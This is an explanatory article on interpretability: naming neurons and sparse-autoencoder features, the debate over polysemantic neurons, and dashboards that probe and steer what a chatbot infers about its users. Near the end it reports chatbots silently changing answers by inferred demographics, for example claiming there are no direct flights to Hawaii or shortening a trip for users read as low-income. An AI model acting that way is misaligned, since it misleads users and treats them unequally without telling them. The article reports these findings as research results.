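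In their main illustration, neuron 1 had a highest activation of 10.90 across 1,370 photographs. Photographs that reached at least 80% of this value (8.72) became the examples, and those at or below 20% (2.18) became the counterexamples. The dataset listed the objects in each photograph, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million concepts from Wikipedia. A program then searched the hierarchy for the concept that best separated the two sets, and its top result was "crosswalk".

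The program ranks concepts by *coverage*, the share of photographs that a concept puts in the correct set. "Crosswalk" scored 0.994, but high coverage is weak evidence that a concept describes what activates a neuron. If 5 photographs activate a neuron strongly and 995 do not, a concept that appears in none of the 1,000 photographs scores 0.995.

In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues tested each label on new pictures. Neuron 1 had the label "crosswalk", so they searched Google Images for that word and ran 186 of the results through the network. The neuron was active for 165 of them, or 89%, compared with 29% of the pictures found using other labels. They accepted a label if more than 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. Fourteen of the layer's 64 neurons never became active, and 20 of the other 50 received a label that passed.

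| Label | Pictures of the label that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 100% | 74% |
| Shower stall, cistern | 100% | 53% |
| Crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| Open fireplace, coffee table | 89% | 16% |
| Fire hydrant | 6% | 13% |
| Paper towels, jar | 0% | 1% |

The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures activated its neuron. The road neuron passed with a perfect score, but it is also active for three-quarters of the pictures without that label, so a user who sees it active learns very little about whether there is a road.

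The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. The 2023 paper counts a neuron as activated when it reaches 80% of its maximum, but the later article's breakdown by threshold gives the same percentages for any activation above zero. In a second batch of crosswalk pictures, neuron 1's average activation was 4.17, less than half its maximum, so a typical crosswalk picture would have been neither an example nor a counterexample when the program chose the label.

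The new pictures also have problems. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate the neuron were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in the network's training data. In an earlier version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) found that a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch with that name.

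### Telling users how far to trust a name

*Error margins* are meant to show users how reliable a label is. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) introduced them, and Dalal and colleagues include them in their later article. For each label, the researchers measured how often pictures without the named concept activate the neuron at different strengths. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip that divides a large road, is active for 85% of pictures without one. Its activation exceeds 40% of its maximum for only 20% of these pictures, and 60% of its maximum for 3%, so a strong activation is much better evidence of a central reservation than a weak one.

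Combining neurons also reduces false positives. One of the four skyscraper neurons is active for 55% of pictures without a skyscraper, while all four are active for only 13%. But all four are active for only 81% of pictures with a skyscraper, compared with 99% for the single neuron.

The researchers checked the margins on 1,050 photographs after paying crowdworkers to fill in missing object labels. False activations were less common overall than in the Google pictures, but much more common for some labels. Among pictures without a crosswalk, the share that activated neuron 1 above 40% of its maximum rose from 1.5% in the Google pictures to 9.8% in the photographs.

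*ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) presents a tool that lets users run their own images through a network and see bar charts of the neurons' activations and error margins. The charts do not show how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer.

The margins are also easy to misread. For a neuron labelled "buffet", the margin at 20% of the maximum is 12.4%, which is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron. Dalal and colleagues interpret it to mean that at most about 12.4% of the neuron's detections are wrong, but that share can be much higher. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects them all. It will also respond to about 121 of the other 980, so 121 of its 141 detections, or 86%, will be wrong. To tell users how likely a name is to be right for their picture, the tool would also need to account for how common buffets are.

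### Names from a language model

A language model can replace the logic program. Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, lists of the objects in pictures that activated each neuron and in pictures that didn't, and asked what distinguished the two groups. Its labels passed the 80% test for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for concept induction. However, those 27 neurons shared only 14 different labels, many of them broad, such as "living room" and "street scene". Broad labels are easier to confirm but less informative, since telling a user that the living-room neuron was active doesn't help explain why the network answered "living room".

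In a related experiment, people preferred the broader names. The 265 participants saw two sets of pictures and chose which of two lists of concepts better described the difference between them. They chose GPT-4's lists over those from concept induction 63% of the time, and lists written by people over GPT-4's 69% of the time. Concept induction tended to list objects without identifying the scene, such as a bakery. GPT-4 sometimes added concepts that did not belong, such as "public transport" when comparing beauty salons with forest paths. The participants judged descriptions of pictures, not of neurons, so their preferences do not show which method describes a network better.

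Language models now usually name the patterns found in networks that process text. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the network, pick out the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. In most recent work, researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The public website Neuronpedia offers these automatic labels, and several newer methods are meant to improve on them.

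*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the language model test its own explanations. The model uses ten passages that strongly activate a feature to propose four explanations. To test each one, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". In tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all, so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which stop programs from interfering with each other, but not to a sentence about locking a door.

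Han and colleagues scored each label on how reliably texts written from it activate the feature, and on how well it predicts activations on texts the labelling model has not seen. In one layer of the model GPT-OSS-20b, SAGE raised the first score from 0.12 to 0.67 and the second from 0.52 to 0.68. In a layer of Qwen3-4b, the first rose only from 0.12 to 0.23 and the second stayed at 0.65. SAGE raised the first score in all twelve layers tested, but with only ten features per layer, the size of each gain is uncertain.

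More accurate labels can also be harder to read. SAGE's full label for the "can't" feature includes the phrase "orthography/punctuation/newline robust", which most end users wouldn't understand. Someone would have to reword it for them, and could lose the added precision.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to label features, using tests of the model's own labels. The model is first trained to produce a label from a feature's direction, the list of numbers that describes what the feature adds to the activations. It then suggests several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts to match each label. The researchers train the first model to prefer the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly over a weaker but often plausible one. They run two rounds of suggesting, testing and training.

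The table shows how well texts written from each method's labels activated the intended features, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, writes Neuronpedia's default labels, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its better ones.

| Network and layer | Default labels | GPT-5 | Claude | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, second | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
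| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, first | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, second | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer scores highest every time, although in four of the six layers a stronger model alone provides most of the gain over the default labels. Even SAEExplainer's best score is below 60. A label can sound sensible and still fail badly, as when Neuronpedia described a feature as responding to coding syntax and web development, but a text written to match that description did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer identified the feature as responding to the programming language Dart, and a text written to match that label activated it more strongly than the highest value on record.

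However, the training reward counts only the strongest activation that a label's texts produce, so a label that names one reliable trigger can get the maximum reward even if the feature also responds to several other things.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also generate labels from a feature's direction alone. Once trained, their model doesn't need to search a large collection of texts for examples, so labelling takes much less computation. Another language model judged whether its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's, and agreement ranged from about 4% for a late layer of a small model to 80.5% for an early layer of a large one. The highest figure comes from 200 features with especially reliable reference labels, taken from the start of the autoencoder's list. On 1,000 features with equally reliable labels from the whole list, the same model reached 56.1%.

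These figures measure agreement with reference labels, which may themselves be wrong. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not ground truth, since a language model inferred them from passages that strongly activated each feature. They also cite research showing that such labels can be too broad, fail to distinguish one feature from another, or miss a feature's effect on the output. A model trained to reproduce these labels could learn the same faults.

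### Names that fit only the strongest activations

All methods that name a neuron from examples use only a small part of its behaviour. Concept induction compares inputs that activate the neuron above 80% of its maximum with those below 20%, and ignores the rest. Methods that use a language model usually give it only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. A name can fit these examples perfectly and still be wrong for moderate activations, which may be far more common.

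The "n't" label was too broad, so a user would expect the feature to respond to "won't" when it does not. "Road" is too narrow, since the neuron responds to many pictures without that label. Dalal and colleagues describe the two requirements as *recall* and *precision*, terms borrowed from search engines. High recall means that the neuron is active whenever the concept is present, and high precision means that the concept is present whenever the neuron is active. They argue that most labelling methods check only recall. End users usually need precision, because they see that a neuron is active and want to know what that means. Low precision may also reflect how the network works, since networks can spread information over several neurons that each respond to many things.

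One way to test a name is to ask people to predict activations from it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 participants and two features of an image network. The participants studied pictures that activated a feature and described what the pictures had in common. They then used their description to estimate how strongly the feature would respond to each part of new pictures. The score was the correlation between the estimates and the real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

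Most participants identified the concepts, "branches" and "water", but found it much harder to predict the activations. Their average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individual results varied widely, especially for water. A language model that read only written descriptions of the picture parts scored 0.66 and 0.88. Six of the 20 test pictures did not activate the feature at all. The seven participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had written more detailed descriptions. A short name such as "water" is easy to understand but leaves out the detail needed to tell when the feature does not activate.

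These two features were probably also easier to name than most. When Chiaburu and colleagues had language models name and predict hundreds of features across 27 combinations of network, autoencoder and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Poor picture descriptions may explain some of the low scores, since the language models never saw the images. But many of the features may not correspond to anything with a short name.

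## Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

The explanation "a living room, because the sofa neuron fired" is informative only if that neuron responds to little besides sofas. Suppose the sofa neuron in the toy classifier also responded to the fronts of cars. For a photograph of a parked car, its activation might again be 0.9, the last layer would count this towards "living room", and the explanation would mention a sofa that isn't in the photograph. The label "sofa or car front" would be accurate, but users still wouldn't know which of the two the network had detected.

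Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. From about 2020 to 2025, much of the field believed that most neurons in large networks were polysemantic, so naming them one by one looked hopeless. Late in 2026 several researchers reopened the question, and they still disagree.

### More concepts than neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction, a particular mixture of activations across several neurons.

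Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. One possible arrangement is five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart on a plane whose coordinates are the two neurons' activations (for simplicity, these can be negative). A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activations by the coordinates of that concept's arrow and adding the results. If only "dog" is present, at (1, 0), the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two concepts. If both neighbours are present but "dog" is not, their arrows add up to (0.62, 0), which gives 0.62 for "dog" and only 0.19 for each neighbour, so the later layer wrongly detects a dog.

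Such mix-ups are rare if the concepts seldom occur together. They are also milder in a layer with thousands of neurons, which has room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap. But this arrangement means each neuron takes part in many concepts. Since the network could have arranged those concepts in many equally good ways, knowing one thing a neuron responds to barely helps predict the others.

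Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others, including a network that has enough neurons to give each concept its own but represents concepts as directions that don't line up with individual neurons. With two neurons and two concepts, for example, one concept could raise both activations while the other raised the first and lowered the second. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts.

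In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023 that made single neurons look unpromising. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

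### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The sparse autoencoder, whose features several of the labelling methods above try to name, became the standard tool. It has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activations as x̂:

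z = f(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of offsets, and f typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalises the total strength of the m features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer versions replace the penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

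Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (0.6, 0.8) for cat faces, (1, 0) for car fronts and (0, 1) for dogs, with the offsets at zero. A cat feature at strength 5 rebuilds the activations exactly, and so do a car feature at 3 and a dog feature at 4 together. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lower for the cat feature alone (0.5) than for the car and dog features together (0.7). The loss is lowest, at 0.4975, when the cat feature is set to 4.95, so the penalty that keeps the description short also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too weak.

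In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 for readability, compared with 0 for the median neuron. Because each feature has a known direction, researchers can also strengthen or remove it and observe how the output changes.

But the loss does not measure whether an autoencoder's features are meaningful. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a dictionary of many nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few in use at a time, may still not match concepts people recognise. In their experiments on image networks, the established measures of an autoencoder's quality did not correlate with one another or with how well explanations of its features predicted activations. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can yield different features. In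 *absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. A user might then see that the "dog" feature is inactive on a picture of a pug and wrongly conclude that the network missed the dog. Even networks with random weights can yield features that look plausible.

The autoencoder also loses part of the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activations in a language model with the rebuilt ones. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though the conversion into computing power is hard to get right. Newer autoencoders have appeared since 2024, but whatever any autoencoder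 fails to rebuild remains unlabeled, and an explanation based on the labels may therefore miss the reason for an answer.

### The argument that neurons are already clean

Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now believes he and others misread it. In the October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers can study neurons directly, without first using a second network to untangle them. He works at Goodfire, an AI company that does interpretability research.

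Cammarata's first evidence comes from re-examining InceptionV1. Its neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another famous example, a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later layer reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

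He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the improved version, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a good test of superposition, because a shortage of neurons should make neurons in the smallest network mix unrelated concepts the most. Instead, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

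For language models, he gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, so he counts each sign separately and calls each one a *pole*.

| Estimated share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

These shares count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with one role when positive and another when negative counts as two successes. A user would have to know the neuron's sign as well as its name.

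Cammarata argues that much of what still looks polysemantic comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who followed the neuron through training can see how these are connected. An end user who was told only that it detects "iy" would be baffled to see it fire on "do it yourself", so a short label can be misleading even when researchers understand the neuron.

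Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two views. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors expects something like superposition there, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Neurons could then be readable even if the network compresses many concepts into the residual stream.

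### Weak activations and the Titanic neuron

The 90% figure depends on how strongly a neuron must fire before its response counts. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines, other technology of the period, and more general stories of voyages. This neuron has one meaning if an audit counts only strong activations, but if the audit includes weak ones, it has a cluster of related meanings, and someone has to decide whether to count them as one.

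Some of the Titanic neuron's functions seemed unrelated only because of a flaw in the tool. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" was coming next, but the tool used only the text before each activation to interpret it. Better tools would raise the count of clean neurons in such cases, while a stricter definition of "one thing" would lower it. Auditors may also disagree about whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one function or two.

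Researchers can set the cut-off as a percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. If a neuron fires strongly on only one token in 10,000, the top 1% of its activations covers 100 tokens in every 10,000, and 99 of them are weak. A cut-off at half the maximum would keep only strong responses, but one unusually high value could make the cut-off too high. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons. In the samples he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered, though the samples are small and "not arbitrary" is a looser standard than "one job".

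So a user has more reason to trust a neuron's name when the neuron responds strongly, as with the central-reservation neuron. A strong response from the Titanic neuron is good evidence that the text is about the Titanic, but a weak one might mean only that the text mentions someone taking a boat.

### Tests on language models

In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, at least for that model.

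The paper then traces which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and groups that neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others had more, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

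Written descriptions of the neurons also passed several tests. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In another test, a language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and its predictions recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. These results are far better than the 2023 figures, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then.

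Other evidence is less encouraging. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post, reports that most neurons in the smaller model Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic and dense (active much of the time). This could be consistent with the more encouraging evidence if many of those activations are too weak to matter, but a user who sees only that a neuron is "on" cannot tell whether its activation is strong enough to matter.

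A group that publishes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons a model needs if its prediction error may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In each of the four families of standard models tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed for each token rose:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
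|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The group also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out neurons that are always in use. When those are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they reported. None of this refutes the claim that a typical neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But it does mean that even with perfect labels, a single word would still involve hundreds of thousands of named events.

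The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results hold for gibberish, for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and for patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron may play a different role in these inputs than in ordinary text, and users have the most reason to want an explanation when the input is unusual.

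Several researchers think the essay promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because naming each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that we still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

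### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

People disagree partly because there are two ways to give a neuron a meaning. Most labels describe what makes it fire, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what it contributes to the output. Whenever a neuron in a language model fires, it adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and that list may make particular words more likely.

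One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it has one simple effect on the output, which its automatic label omits. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

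Users could therefore need either description, depending on what they want to know. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "John" would be puzzled by "this neuron responds to passwords and the Bible". They would understand "this neuron promotes the word John", but would not learn from it what in the question activated the neuron.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons using both kinds of evidence and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the model's behaviour through single neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods.

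## Can a chatbot show users what it has inferred about them?

In the methods described so far, researchers start with a neuron or a feature and look for a name that fits it. To build a linear probe, they instead start with a property that people already understand, such as the user's age group, and look for the combination of activations that best predicts it. An end user can understand the result without knowing anything about neurons.

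*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts how the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what she should wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. Portuguese grammar had revealed a guess about her gender that could have stayed hidden in English. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot might be guessing about its users.

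*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard beside it, built by their group at Harvard. The dashboard shows the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change each one. The chatbot is Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023. Current models are far more capable and may not make the same mistakes. The method works on any model whose activations are accessible, but for most commercial chatbots, only the company that runs them has that access.

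### Reading a user from the activations

Training a probe requires conversations in which the user's attributes are known. Real ones are scarce, so the researchers generated 13,900 synthetic conversations by having language models play users of specified ages, genders and backgrounds. They originally included non-binary users but removed that category because the data and the resulting probes mixed gender identity with sexual orientation. Without that category, the gender reading is wrong for every non-binary user.

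For each category, such as "older adult", a probe calculates

p = σ(w · x), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the text, and w is a list of weights of the same length. Like a neuron, the probe computes a weighted sum, the score s. The function σ turns the score into the reading, a number between 0 and 1. With just two activations, 2 and 1, and weights of 1 and −0.5, the score would be 1.5 and the reading 0.82. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the chatbot's.

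TalkTuner uses one set of probes to read what the chatbot has inferred about the user and another to control its answers. To train the reading probes, the researchers added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. The control probes use the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers. The added sentence prompts the model for the attribute, but it is absent when the model writes an ordinary answer. A direction found with it may therefore work poorly for changing answers, even if it reads the attribute well.

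The reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate on the synthetic conversations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of this accuracy the text alone could explain, using a classifier based on counts of words and short word sequences, without the model's activations. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, and every reading probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. This is unsurprising because the role-played users were designed to reveal their attributes. Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the model represents the user internally.

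Text written by real people is a better test. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, applied probes trained on synthetic conversations to Reddit comments. The probes predicted the commenters' self-reported gender with 89.5% accuracy, though a classifier using only word counts might also do well. Results on real chatbot conversations look weaker. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that demographic probes on two such datasets generally beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers. A dashboard that works well in a demonstration could therefore be close to guessing in everyday use.

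### Changing the inferred user

High accuracy would show only that the information is present. To find out whether it affects the answers, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

x′ = x + Nw

In the two-number example, N = −2 changes the activations from (2, 1) to (0, 2). The score falls from 1.5 to −1, and the reading from 0.82 to 0.27. TalkTuner makes this kind of change while the chatbot is writing, so a user who selects "older adult" gets answers meant for an older adult without adding any text to the conversation.

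The researchers tested steering on 30 questions for each attribute. With the control probes, the answers suited the selected kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some changes harmlessly adjusted tone or content, but others withheld information. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low and asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights. The answer doesn't mention income, so a user who sees only this version has no reason to suspect that someone else would get a different one.

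In the 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues traced how the user's words affect the chatbot's answers through its internal representation, in several open models. They first measured how the user's attributes affected the representation, and deleted words to see how much each one changed the probe's reading. They then edited the representation directly and compared the answers to 120 requests. Editing the representation had the same effect on the answers as stating the attribute in the conversation. Gradually raising the user's socioeconomic status gradually raised the prices of the items the chatbot suggested.

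This is strong evidence that the directions can control the answers, but weaker evidence that they normally do, because adding a large amount of the "older adult" direction to the activations may work much like adding those words to the prompt. A stricter test is to remove the direction when it arises from an ordinary conversation and check whether the answers change.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compares how far demographic cues shift a model's activations with how far they shift its recommendations. The researchers wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended by asking for five films. One conversation in each pair contained cues such as slang, food or cultural references, but did not name a demographic group. Across five models, the highest correlation between the two shifts was 0.87. Cues associated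 with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models. Cues associated with white users did not change them in any model, and the correlation for those cues was weak.

In tests on three of the models, removing the direction during generation could suppress the shift. This often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. But when a conversation contained two kinds of cue, removing the influence of one while leaving the other intact worked much better for some models and attributes than for others. A user who switches off "gender" on a dashboard may therefore also change how the chatbot responds to signs of age.

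### What people did with the dashboard

In the TalkTuner user study, 19 participants, most of them highly educated, tried three versions of the interface: an ordinary chat window, one that also displayed the readings, and one that also let them change the readings. After six turns of conversation, the readings were correct 78% of the time on average. They were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns, when the chatbot had less information about the user.

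Participants could use the controls to change one attribute and repeat a question, and some discovered biased behaviour this way. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set their socioeconomic status to low. The chatbot shortened the trip to eight days without mentioning the change. A display alone would not have revealed this, because it shows the status the chatbot has inferred but not how that status affects its answers.

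Seven participants said the dashboard made the system more transparent, and participants also felt more in control. Accurate readings made some participants trust the chatbot more, while signs of stereotyping reduced trust. This mixed response is closer to appropriate trust than a uniform increase would be.

Accurate readings could also be unpleasant. One participant described "an uncomfortable element" in the thought of an AI analysing who they were, and others worried about privacy. Another preferred to see and adjust the estimates if the chatbot was going to make them anyway. Weaver cites an example from Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, in which a car dealer's chatbot talks casually with a buyer and forms a good estimate of how much the buyer is ready to spend. The dealer could use that estimate whether or not the buyer sees it.

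The study relied mostly on what a small, unrepresentative group said about their experience. It can't show how often ordinary users would notice a bias, or whether the dashboard would improve their decisions.

### Wrong about the user, right about the model

A dashboard might tell a woman that the chatbot has inferred she is a man. The probe may be misreading the activations, or the chatbot may really be treating her as a man. In the second case, the reading is faithful and explains why the chatbot keeps recommending suits. The TalkTuner researchers observed that readings which were wrong about the user "nonetheless reflected model behavior". To explain the chatbot's answers, a reading needs to match how the chatbot treats the user, even if it is wrong about the user.

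Measuring what a chatbot has inferred about a user requires a reference point other than the user's true attributes. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the attribute that the model's behaviour implies, which they call a *revealed belief*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and added a request for a made-up Wikipedia profile of the user, or for an obituary. If both texts described a man, the revealed belief was "male", whatever the user's actual gender.

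They then trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers about gender matched the user's true gender in 61% of conversations and the revealed belief in 73%. Scoring it only against true genders would therefore underrate how well it explains Llama. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. Such a probe learns to predict the user's actual gender, which can differ from Llama's guess. TalkTuner's probes learned from the attributes assigned to the role-played users, so they have the same weakness wherever the chatbot misjudged a user.

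When asked directly what gender it thought the user was, the chatbot was less accurate, giving the true gender 56% of the time. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the trained reader got 47% right, while asking directly got 26% or 6%, depending on the form of the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

The researchers also found that a reader that used only one middle layer was often accurate, but when they used it to steer the activations, its reading changed while the model's behaviour did not. Steering worked when the reader had access to all layers. This fault would be easy to miss in a dashboard built on the single-layer version, because a user could correct "male" to "female" and see the correction displayed while the chatbot kept giving the same answers.

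### Why "mum of three" can read as 50% male

Even a faithful reading can mislead people when it is shown as a percentage. A 2026 follow-up to TalkTuner trained similar probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model. They gave a message containing "as a mum of three" a reading of 50% male, which looks absurd.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds and log-odds. A reading of p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds equal the score s that the probe computes before σ converts it into a reading.

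| Message | Reading for "male" | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 2.75 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 249 to 1 | 5.5 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

"Dad" raises the log-odds by about 2.75 and "mum" lowers them by the same amount, so the two words are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Each changes the odds by a factor of about 16. The resulting percentages look lopsided because a neutral message already reads as 94% male, and "mum" only brings that down to about 50%. If the neutral reading had been 50%, the same words would have produced readings of 94% male and 94% female.

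On a dashboard, the bar would move by less than 6 percentage points for "dad" and drop by 44 points for "mum". A user might wrongly conclude that the model reacts much more strongly to mothers than to fathers, or that it does not recognize the word "mum". The dashboard could avoid this confusion by marking the reading for a neutral message and showing how far the conversation has moved the bar from there.

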